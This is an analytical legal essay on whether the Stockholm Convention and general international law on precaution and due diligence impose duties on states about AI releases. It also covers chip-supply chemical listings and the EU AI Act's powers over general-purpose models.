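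The wording's effect on final decisions would be difficult to measure. Every listing since 2001 has taken place under the same text of Article 8, so there is no earlier period without the wording to compare. There is stronger evidence that it influenced the Committee, where members used it to reach agreement on Dechlorane Plus and UV-328. Without those agreements, the Conference would have had no recommendation to adopt in 2023.

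### The Convention in court

Courts have used the Convention mostly as background. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), an American manufacturer claimed compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement after Canada ended the use of lindane, an insecticide, on canola seed. The arbitrators rejected every claim. They declined to judge the science and asked whether the Canadian regulator had acted in good faith and within its mandate. The 2009 listing of lindane under the Stockholm Convention was part of the evidence that other governments shared Canada's concern. The company would have had a harder time portraying Canada's ban as a pretext once most of the world had agreed to one. Listing a chemical therefore helps a cautious regulator, but that benefit does not depend on the precaution wording.

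In 2005, Sweden proposed listing PFOS under the Convention on its own, while the European Union was still working out a common position. In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Sweden had broken its duty to cooperate loyally with the Union. The case was about who may speak for Europe, and Sweden's wish to act early against a dangerous chemical did not excuse it. The Union's own regulation on POPs is more openly precautionary than the treaty, since its first article refers to the precautionary "principle", a term Europe failed to get into the Convention.

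India's Supreme Court relied on precaution most directly. On 13 May 2011, two weeks after the Conference listed endosulfan, it issued an interim order stopping the production, sale and use of the insecticide throughout India. The court based the order on the constitutional right to life and on the precautionary principle, which its earlier judgments had already made part of Indian law. The treaty could not have stopped endosulfan in India, because the new listing did not bind the country.

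## Does the Convention apply to AI at all?

The Stockholm Convention does not apply to AI. It regulates chemicals, and none of its articles or annexes limits what an AI developer may release. It restricts some materials used in chips, cables and data centres, but it has probably had little effect on the supply of AI hardware so far.

### Why AI falls outside the treaty

Articles 1, 3, 5 and 6 of the Convention do not apply to software. Article 1 limits the Convention's objective to protection from POPs, and the control measures in the other three articles all concern chemicals, or stockpiles and wastes that contain them.

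The treaty's duties also fall on governments, while companies make most decisions to deploy AI. Only states and regional organisations of states can join the treaty, so OpenAI or Google could not become Parties. A Party could pass a law on AI releases, but that law would not implement the treaty.

The listing procedure cannot bring AI under the Convention either. Article 8 lets a Party propose "a chemical", and the Secretariat must check that the proposal contains the information in Annex D, which includes the chemical's structure. Suppose a government proposed an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model has no molecular structure and no half-life in water, although it does persist in a loose sense, because nobody can recall the copies, and it spreads far from the company that released it. The Committee may apply the screening criteria flexibly, but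 only to the evidence about a chemical, so it could not use that flexibility to treat a model as one. The proposal would fail at the Secretariat's check, before the Committee saw it.

Article 3(3), the rule on new pesticides and industrial chemicals, has the same limit. If a company used an AI system to design a flame retardant that behaved like a POP, a Party with an assessment scheme would have to regulate with the aim of preventing its production. The Party would have the same duty if a chemist had designed the substance without AI, and Article 3(3) would not require it to do anything about the AI system.

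The Parties could amend the Convention to cover AI. But it is a chemicals treaty, so they would have to rewrite its objective, duties and listing criteria, which would in effect mean negotiating a new treaty.

### Could the preamble express a general commitment?

The best argument for a wider reading relies on the preamble, where the Parties acknowledge that precaution "underlies the concerns of all the Parties". That phrase does not mention chemicals, so one could read it as a declaration by 186 Parties about how they treat uncertain dangers in general. Article 1 lends this reading some support by referring to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which covers environmental threats of every kind. On this view, a government that bans a flame retardant on incomplete evidence should not allow the release of a powerful AI model merely because the evidence of harm is incomplete.

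That may be a fair political criticism of a government, but it is a wrong reading of the treaty, because the same sentence places precaution "within this Convention". The statements just before that sentence also show which "concerns" it means. They describe the "health concerns" from exposure to POPs, the contamination of Arctic foods and the need for global action on these chemicals.

Article 1's reference to Principle 15 doesn't widen the treaty, because it is only background to the objective of protecting people and the environment from persistent organic pollutants. Principle 15 itself is about environmental damage, and many of the harms people fear from AI, such as cyberattacks, are not mainly environmental.

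The negotiating history makes the wider reading even less likely. Several governments refused to accept the word "principle" in a treaty about a dozen chemicals, so they can hardly have intended to accept a precautionary duty covering every technology. A preamble also mainly helps to interpret a treaty's articles, and the Convention has no article about AI for its preamble to help interpret.

### The United States and China

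Even if the Convention did cover AI, it would not bind the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The United States had not ratified the Convention by 31 May 2026, according to the United Nations status list. It has signed the Convention, but this has a limited effect. A signatory that still intends to ratify a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and the Convention's purpose is to control persistent organic pollutants (POPs).

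The United States was one of the first countries to press for the treaty. According to PANNA's *POPs Treaty Achieves 50th Ratification*, a report by a group that campaigns against pesticides, the legislation needed for ratification stalled in Congress. The main dispute was over what the United States should do when the Conference listed a new chemical. The Bush administration favoured giving the Environmental Protection Agency complete discretion over whether to ban it at home.

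PANNA objected that this would separate the United States from international decisions and undermine the spirit of the Convention. The objection is understandable, but the Convention already lets Parties do much the same thing, and eighteen have declared that a new listing binds them only if they ratify it.

China is one of the eighteen. It ratified the Convention on 13 August 2004 and has since accepted the listings that the Conference adopted from 2009 to 2017. It accepted the most recent of these in March 2023. The status list records no Chinese acceptance of any later listing. The treaty therefore does not yet bind China on several of the chemicals most relevant to electronics, although Chinese law may restrict them anyway.

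Much of the AI supply chain is elsewhere. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not on the list of Parties. In 2021, South Korea, a major maker of memory chips, accepted the listing of perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a chemical once used in chipmaking. Japan, which supplies many chipmaking materials, opted out of that listing in 2020 but withdrew its opt-out in February 2025.

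### Listed chemicals in AI hardware

The Convention's only significant connection to AI is through hardware. Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers (photolithography), then remove material along the pattern (etching). They used to rely on PFOS and PFOA for some of this work. Both are listed under the Convention and belong to the PFAS family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. Other listed chemicals have served as flame retardants and softeners in the plastic around cables and components.

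The table below combines the open exemptions listed in the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions* with the 2025 decisions. South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment reproduced those decisions in *Informing the Industry, Interested, and Affected Parties about the Specific Exemptions Available* (2026).

| Chemical | Possible link to AI hardware | Relevant exemptions | Does the listing bind China? |
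|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | Chipmaking, in the past | None for chips; hard-metal plating and some fire-fighting foam | Yes |
| PFOA | Photolithography and etching, in the past | Expired for chips almost everywhere | No |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs) | Some semiconductors, coatings and cables | Chips for replacement parts only | No |
| Dechlorane Plus | Flame retardant in cables and electronics | Aerospace, defence, medical imaging and some replacement parts | No |
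| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | PVC and rubber | None still open | Yes |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) | PVC cables and pipe insulation | Cables in construction, insulating foam and others | No |
| Decabromodiphenylethane (DBDPE) | Flame retardant in plastics | Not listed | – |

**PFOA.** The Conference listed PFOA in 2019 with an exemption for photolithography and etching. The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* gives different expiry dates for different Parties:

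- 4 July 2025 for the European Union, the United Kingdom and Norway
- 3 December 2025 for Switzerland and Viet Nam
- 2 June 2026 for South Korea
- 6 April 2028 for Argentina, where three companies had asked to import electronic articles containing the chemical

Chipmakers had stopped using PFOA before any of these dates and no longer needed the exemption. The industry's associations told the Review Committee in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Statement on Phaseout of PFOA* (2024) that chipmakers had ended all intentional use in photolithography and etching by 2023.

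The PFOA listing doesn't bind the United States, Taiwan or China, but their associations also signed the statement. Chipmakers there may have switched partly because they share suppliers and customers with companies in countries that the listing does bind. National and European rules on PFOA also encouraged the switch, so it's hard to tell how much of it is due to the treaty.

Traces of PFOA may remain in chipmaking machines. SEMI, a trade group for the companies that supply chipmakers, found that any PFOA in the machines' fluorinated parts was an unintended impurity that served no purpose. The Committee's draft exemptions would have covered new and old machines, factory infrastructure and refurbishment parts, but the Register's exemption for chipmaking covers only photolithography and etching.

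**LC-PFCAs** might seem a greater threat to new AI chips, because their exemptions cover only semiconductors designed for replacement parts. Exemptions for replacement parts for ships with combustion engines and for vehicles no longer in mass production can last until 2041. Those for other replacement parts have the usual five-year limit. The United Nations sent formal notices of the 2025 listings in October and December of that year, so the bans take effect in late 2026 and the five-year exemptions end in late 2031.

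No exemption covers chips for new AI servers, so manufacturers in countries bound by the listing could not use LC-PFCAs to make them. This matters only if AI chip makers still need these chemicals, and they probably do not. If they did, the industry would presumably have asked for an exemption for new chips too. The exemptions for ships and discontinued vehicles also suggest that the remaining need is mostly in older designs.

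The flame retardant Dechlorane Plus has no exemption for new computers or ordinary data-centre cables, so manufacturers in countries that have accepted its listing need a different one. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Thailand have opted out. The exemption for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) in construction wires and cables presumably covers the wiring of a data-centre building but not the cables inside a server. Another MCCP exemption covers flexible insulating foam, which builders often put around chilled-water pipes.

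Some data centres cool their chips by immersing them in fluorinated liquids, which are also PFAS. But the Convention lists only four groups of PFAS, and the common cooling liquids do not appear to be among them. The remaining exemptions for PFOS and PFOA firefighting foam are for liquid-fuel fires. In a data centre, they would apply to fires at the diesel tanks for backup generators, since operators usually protect server rooms with gas or water.

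DBDPE could eventually matter more because it is so common in plastics. Its screening is due in September 2026, so the Conference could list it in 2029 at the earliest if each stage takes a year, and the ban would take effect about a year later.

The Convention also affects what happens to old hardware. Under Article 6, when equipment containing a listed chemical becomes waste, a Party must normally ensure that disposal destroys the chemical or transforms it irreversibly. The article also prohibits recycling that could put the chemical back into use. An exception for waste with a low POP content may cover many discarded servers. These rules could raise the cost of recycling AI hardware, but they do not affect whether a company may train or release a model.

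### Has any listing reduced the supply of AI chips?

The Convention has probably not reduced chip production by a measurable amount. PFOA is the best test, because chipmakers definitely used it and have since had to replace it. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes years of work and significant investment, but does not mention lost production or shortages. It would have had reason to mention them, because in the same statement it asked the Committee for lenient treatment of other chemicals. Companies also finished the change in 2023, while the exemption gave them until at least 2025. The LC-PFCA and MCCP bans are too recent to have had much effect.

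A future listing of short-chain PFAS could be more disruptive. The industry still relies on these chemicals, knows of no alternative to many of them, and has warned that replacing them may be even harder than replacing PFOS and PFOA. Neither of the two new proposals on the Convention's agenda for September 2026 concerned short-chain PFAS.

If a government did propose them, the industry would ask for exemptions. It has already urged the Committee to consider how critical each chemical is and how long companies need to test substitutes. The Conference would probably agree to at least some exemptions, judging by those that governments granted in 2025.

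## Does general international law require precaution about AI?

The Stockholm Convention does not cover AI, so a duty of precaution about AI would have to come from elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues look for it in general international law, the rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

The leading rulings do not establish a general duty to take precautions about AI. Courts have made precaution part of a state's duty to prevent environmental harm, and human rights bodies expect states to protect people from foreseeable threats to life. The human rights duty is the better basis for a claim about AI, but it leaves governments free to choose how they protect people, so it would seldom determine whether a company may release a particular model.

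### The argument for a duty

Druzin and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It reaches beyond the environment, to public health and dangerous technologies. The Stockholm Convention is part of their evidence for this.
3. AI poses a threat of serious or irreversible damage, because many experts fear that it could cause human extinction and nobody can rule that out.
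4. Precaution obliges states to act on such a threat and does not merely permit them to.
5. The human right to life turns this into a duty to regulate AI, including AI that private companies develop.

Druzin and colleagues' conclusion applies only to governments. They accept that human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, and they leave the form of regulation to later work. Their argument about the right to life could still hold if precaution turned out not to be a general principle, because states already have a duty to protect life.

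### Is precaution a general rule?

Unwritten international law includes general principles as well as customary law. These principles are ideas that legal systems widely share, such as good faith, and courts use them mostly to fill gaps in the law.

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle, though some of their evidence is about customary law. They cite treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, the oceans and biodiversity, along with several textbooks. Much of this supports the narrower claim that precaution is a principle of international environmental law, not of international law as a whole. At one point they write that precaution is "generally considered as part of the general principles of international environmental law".

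They also cite a ruling that goes against them, EC–Biotech (2006), which concerned European delays in approving genetically modified products. The WTO panel observed that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a rule of general or customary law. No international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. Three later opinions came closer to recognising it but did not quite settle the question.

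The earliest is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion on deep-sea mining by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). A mining company needs a state to sponsor it, and the mining regulations require sponsoring states to apply precaution. The chamber held that the regulations had turned the Rio Declaration's non-binding statement on precaution into a binding obligation.

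The chamber also held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence (the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from activities under its control), even where the regulations do not apply. A state fails in that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" when the science is incomplete. On customary law, the chamber found only that the growing number of treaties with precaution clauses had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution customary, which implies that it was not customary yet.

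A group of small island states later asked the tribunal about climate change. ITLOS (2024) answered that when scientific certainty is lacking, states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The duty is clear, but the judges based it on a treaty, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which already defines pollution to include substances that are likely to do harm as well as those that have done it. The judges quoted the 2011 sentence about a trend but did not say that the trend was complete.

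The most important of the three is the climate opinion that the International Court of Justice gave in July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court held that customary law includes duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to co-operate in protecting it. It treated precaution instead as one of the "guiding principles" that help to interpret and apply other rules. It left the "polluter pays" principle out of the applicable law. The judges wrote "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, avoiding the long-running dispute over which term to use.

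Even so, the court agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. Precaution, "where applicable", therefore guides what states must do under the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. In a University of Auckland paper, Caroline Foster welcomes the opinion for embracing the principle "with thoroughness and care" and explaining how it informs both treaties and custom.

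That seems right, but precaution can inform a duty without creating one. On the court's account, a state must already have a duty to prevent some kind of harm before precaution stops it from waiting for certainty. So the label "general principle" matters less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They need an existing duty that covers the harms of AI.

### Does it reach beyond the environment?

The customary duty in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion is to prevent harm to the environment. The General Assembly had asked only about the climate, so the Court did not decide whether precaution applies to other dangers.

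The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this argument but offer several kinds of evidence against it.

The Stockholm Convention has been cited, along with other treaties, as an example of precaution in public health. But the Convention protects health from pollution, so Trouwborst could accept the example without changing his mind. It is also weak evidence that states regard precaution as a general legal principle, since several governments agreed to the text only because it avoided the word "principle".

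The WTO's agreement on food safety is a better example, since food hazards need not involve the environment. But its article on insufficient evidence permits governments to act and does not require them to.

European Union law comes closest to supporting the argument. In *Artegodan* (2002), drug companies challenged the European Commission's decision to withdraw slimming medicines from the market. The court held that precaution extends to health and consumer safety, even though the EU treaty mentions it only under environmental policy. It also held that precaution requires authorities to act against potential risks and put health before economic interests. The companies still won, partly because the Commission had no new evidence about the medicines. The ruling is about EU law and does not bind the United States or China.

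Druzin and colleagues also appeal to history. The Rio Declaration opens by placing human beings at the centre of its concerns. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which is unrelated to the chemicals treaty, warned that people could do "incalculable harm" with their power to transform their surroundings. On this view, it would be odd for a principle meant to protect people to cover river pollution but not a technology that might kill everyone.

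This is a good reason for governments to extend the principle, but weaker proof that they have done so. Principle 15 refers to measures to prevent "environmental degradation", a limit ITLOS pointed out in 2011. The International Court of Justice repeated in 2025 that a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

The evidence therefore doesn't clearly establish an international duty of precaution outside environmental cases. International rulings treat precaution as a duty mainly in those cases, and the clearest international rule outside them only permits it. EU law imposes the duty more widely, but only for Europe.

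The environmental duty does affect AI in one way, through the electricity AI uses. The 2025 opinion covers greenhouse gas emissions from private activities, and the court thought it important that states require impact assessments for particularly significant projects. A very large data centre with its own gas turbines might well qualify. An assessment could affect where and how a company builds the data centre, but not which models it releases.

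### Is the threat of extinction plausible enough?

Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last group. Their evidence is mostly expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

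They compare this to the position of small island states in the climate talks of 1991, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told delegates that the island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

The legal threshold is fairly low, because "plausible indications" need not show that harm is probable. The International Court of Justice weighs likelihood and severity together, so a very grave harm can count even if it is unlikely. The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law, took the same view in its 2001 articles on cross-border harm, which define risk to include a low probability of disaster.

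But a court needs some basis for thinking the harm might occur. In the climate opinions, judges could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which explain how warming causes damage and state how confident the scientists are. A survey shows that informed people are worried, but it does not explain how the harm would happen or what would prevent it.

A claim about a more specific danger would probably have a better chance in court. If government testers found that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the court would have a written record of how the harm could happen and when officials knew about it. The possible harm would be smaller than extinction but much easier to foresee. Druzin and colleagues focus on extinction, which makes their moral case as strong as possible but their legal case harder.

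### Must states act, or may they?

When a ruling describes precaution as a duty, it matters who sued whom. Governments often invoke precaution to defend a measure they have already taken, and judges then need only find that the measure was allowed, without deciding whether it was required.

In *Pillbox 38* (2016), for example, a company that sold electronic cigarettes challenged new EU restrictions. The facts are close to those of an AI release. Druzin and colleagues quote the Court of Justice of the European Union as holding that the authorities had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible health risks from "a relatively new product on the market". Those words describe a duty, but the court did not have to decide what would have followed if the EU had done nothing, because the EU had already acted and the company lost.

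*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) is stronger support because the state lost for doing too little. In January 2000, a dam failed at a plant in Baia Mare that extracted gold with cyanide, and contaminated water escaped into the rivers. A man who lived nearby complained to the European Court of Human Rights but could not prove that the pollution had worsened his son's asthma. The court still found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public, and it cited precaution in support.

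So a state can break the law without anyone proving injury to health. But the case is a limited guide to AI, because everyone knew cyanide was poisonous and an accident had already happened, whereas the danger of extinction from AI is uncertain.

Druzin and colleagues also consider a reading of precaution that puts the burden of proof on developers. They concede that this reading lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in Pulp Mills. They still find it logical because, as Judge Weeramantry argued in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, the party creating the danger often holds most of the information about it. They conclude that governments should not authorise AI products until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood".

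The point about information is sound and supports making developers disclose what they know, but it does not justify the conclusion. Nobody fully understands the potential effects of a large AI model, so this standard would amount to a ban. Wiener gave the same warning about requiring proof of no harm in general.

### The right to life

Human rights law avoids several of these problems. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life whether or not the threat is environmental. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained what this requires of states in its 2019 General Comment 36. As Druzin and colleagues summarise it, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including disease, industrial accidents and gun violence. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. It must also regulate private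 companies, and it can be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

The argument is strongest when an AI system would plainly threaten life, such as by helping someone poison a city's water. No one would then need to decide whether precaution is a principle, an approach or a custom.

The difficulty is again how uncertain a threat may be. General Comment 36 endorses precaution expressly, but in a passage about environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The case law is mixed:

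- In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people.
- In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), neighbours of a nuclear power station objected to its new licence. The same court found that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. The case was about access to a court and not the right to life, but it shows how judges may treat a small chance of a technological disaster.
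- In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that states must guard against dangerous activities such as the running of a waste site. Methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts warned of it.
- In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee was willing to consider threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. It found no breach of the right to life, because Australia still had time to act.

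Druzin and colleagues overstate *Öneryıldız* by citing it as a case about a merely potential threat. The state was liable for ignoring a specific warning about a known hazard at a known place, and people died. The weakness of the Billy decision is that the committee took a distant threat seriously but then treated its distance as a reason to find no violation.

Human rights bodies are starting to address AI. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council in 2026 that states should use systematic due diligence to prevent, assess and remedy AI risks. The report covers the design, sale and deployment of AI, with particular emphasis on high-risk public and military uses. Such reports do not bind states, but they make it harder for a government to argue later that the risks were unforeseeable.

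### Could due diligence become a general duty?

The duty could also come from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule is not about the environment, and it could arguably apply if a government knew that a company on its territory was about to release a model that criminals would use to attack hospitals abroad. But the word "knowingly" makes it a poor fit for harms that are still unproven.

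Lawyers disagree about how far a duty of due diligence extends. McDonald (2019), a British government lawyer, argues that due diligence can be part of a specific rule, but that whether it applies and what it requires depend on that rule. If so, no free-standing duty of diligence applies to AI.

The International Law Commission took up the topic of due diligence in 2025, and its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the project as work in progress. Penelope Ridings, who leads the project, told legal advisers at the Council of Europe that it is often unclear what due diligence requires and when and where it applies. In a lecture for LCIL, a Cambridge research centre, she asked whether the 2025 climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other duties.

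Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the commission, points out in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that most of the detailed practice comes from environmental and climate law, and warns that some of it may not transfer to general law without distortion. An earlier study group at the International Law Association gave up because it had no workable method. Oyarzábal also thinks the commission should examine what a state "ought to have known", especially about shared risks such as those in cyberspace. That standard would suit AI much better than "knowingly", because a government could not escape its duty by declining to look into the risks.

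Even the commission's existing work may not apply to software. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the 2001 articles as requiring states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm or minimise the risk. But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A toxic spill plainly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a downloaded file does, even if someone uses it to cause physical damage.

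At present, Druzin and colleagues are describing where the law may be going. Their conclusion will become much easier to defend if the commission eventually endorses a general duty and states accept it.

### What would the duty demand?

Suppose a court did accept that states must exercise due diligence about AI. It would judge a government by its efforts, so a government could comply and harm could still occur. The climate opinions and the human rights cases suggest what those efforts would include:

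- **Finding out.** The International Court of Justice expects states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. For AI this would probably mean testing models or making developers report their own tests.
- **Making and enforcing rules.** A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism that cover private operators as well as public ones. In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has mentioned rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.
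- **Telling others.** States sometimes have to notify and consult countries that a planned activity could seriously harm.

The standard rises with a state's capabilities, so it would be most demanding for the countries where the leading developers work. It would also rise as evidence of risk grows. A government with no way to learn what its developers' models could do would be in the weakest position, since it could hardly claim to have weighed the risk.

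Governments would keep considerable discretion, since human rights courts let them choose among reasonable methods and Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures. But ITLOS held in 2024 that necessary measures are not simply "whatever measures States deem necessary" and must be determined objectively. A government could probably satisfy the duty with compulsory testing and incident reporting instead of a licensing system, but it could not do so by leaving the risks to the market.

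### Who could enforce it?

Nobody could bring a claim after human extinction, so any enforcement would have to come while the harm was still only a risk, which is when international courts are hardest to access.

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The Human Rights Committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have agreed to the procedure. The United States has not agreed to it, and China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Committee monitors.

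Druzin and colleagues are right that human rights tribunals are still the most promising route, but mainly in Europe. Someone could bring a case at the European Court of Human Rights against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, or against France, where Mistral is based. The applicant would have to show that the threat affected them personally. In its 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland, the court rejected four women's complaints for this reason and allowed only their association's complaint to proceed.

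If the duty were found to be owed to every state, any state could object to a breach, even if it had suffered no special injury. It would still need a court with jurisdiction. *A landmark climate verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the 2025 opinion described states' climate obligations this way, but no court has extended this status to a duty about AI. The International Law Commission (2026) began a separate project on obligations owed to every state in July.

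The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The request would not require American or Chinese consent. The opinion would not be binding, but national judges and other governments would cite it, and it would settle some of the questions that Druzin and colleagues raise.

### Would it stop a single release?

Due diligence is mainly about whether a state has a working system for controlling a risk, so a state with one would usually not break the law merely because a company released a single model that later did harm. The company itself would have broken no rule of international law, because the duty falls on states.

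The MOX Plant case of 2001 is the nearest parallel. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The tribunal did not find the situation urgent enough to order that, but it held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them. A country worried about a foreign AI model might similarly get a right to be consulted, but no order to delay the release.

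The duty might bear on a particular model in two situations. The first is when officials ignore a specific warning. If a government's own testers reported that a model could help untrained people make a dangerous virus, and the government had the power to intervene but did nothing, its failure would resemble Turkey's in *Öneryıldız*. The case would be stronger for an open-weight model, because nobody could withdraw it once the danger became obvious.

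A national court can also apply precaution as domestic law, as India's Supreme Court did with endosulfan. Such a court could order a company to suspend an AI model's release in that country, though the model would remain available everywhere else.

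## Which laws can stop an AI release before harm is proved?

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States that lets officials restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model because of harm it might cause. California requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and New York will soon do the same, but neither state's law lets officials hold back a release. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government do so, but none has passed.

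To compare the laws, suppose a company has trained a new model and tested whether it helps people grow a dangerous virus. Biology students who used the model made fewer mistakes than students who used a search engine, but the study was small and the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has been harmed, and the company wants to release the model next month.

### The Council of Europe's convention

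In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. Neither its preamble nor its articles mention precaution. The preamble expresses concern that some uses of AI may undermine human dignity, human rights and democracy, and encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to health and the environment.

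The main duty is in Article 16, an operative provision that is precautionary in substance. Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and those measures must take account of the "severity and probability" of potential impacts. Where appropriate, a Party must also require testing before a system's first use. Because the duty covers potential impacts, a government could act on the virus study without waiting for an outbreak.

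The article is much weaker as a means of stopping a release. Its last paragraph requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers a ban in good faith and decides against it has complied. Each government also decides for itself which uses are incompatible. Because the paragraph covers uses, it suits a ban on scoring citizens better than a delay to a new model. The convention does not assign the burden of proof.

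Article 3 also lets a Party choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies directly or address the risks they pose by other means. The European Union attached a declaration on this point when it ratified the convention on 15 May 2026.

The Council of Europe's AI convention was apparently not yet in force in mid-2026. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no entry-into-force date for the European Union. The Union's ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a Council of Europe member. The United States signed in September 2024, but a signature alone would not oblige it to carry out Article 16.

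### The EU AI Act: precaution without the word

The European Union's treaties include the precautionary principle, and the *Artegodan* ruling on slimming medicines extended it to health. The Union's 2024 AI Act does not name the principle in its articles or its 180 recitals. Judges could still use the principle to interpret an unclear article, because it binds the Union's institutions.

The principle does appear in a companion document, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025. The recitals, or opening statements, of its safety chapter recognise a role for precaution where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. This one explicit reference can have little legal force because it is in the recitals of a voluntary code.

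What the Act can stop depends on the kind of AI.

**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans certain uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans have applied since February 2025. Most apply without proof that a particular product hurt someone, because legislators decided in advance that the whole category was unacceptable. The ban on manipulative systems is an exception because it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Two new prohibitions, on sexual images of people who did not consent and on child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. None of the bans covers the virus model.

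**High-risk systems** include software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the developer must document its risks, test it and complete a conformity assessment, which the developer usually carries out itself. This puts the burden on the developer. National authorities can also order a system off the market if it presents a risk, even when it complies with every rule.

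These rules, the part of the Act that most clearly makes companies show their work before a release, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (EEAS, *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*).

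**General-purpose models.** The virus model would probably fall into this category. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof on this one question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

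The threshold is similar to the numbers in Annex D of the Stockholm Convention. It is a measurable proxy for danger that brings a product under scrutiny, and officials can disregard it when other evidence contradicts it. Crossing it does not stop a release, and the developer does not need the Commission's approval. The developer does have to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

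### Can the European Commission withdraw a model?

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* gives that date for the start of the full role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the Office's enforcement work.

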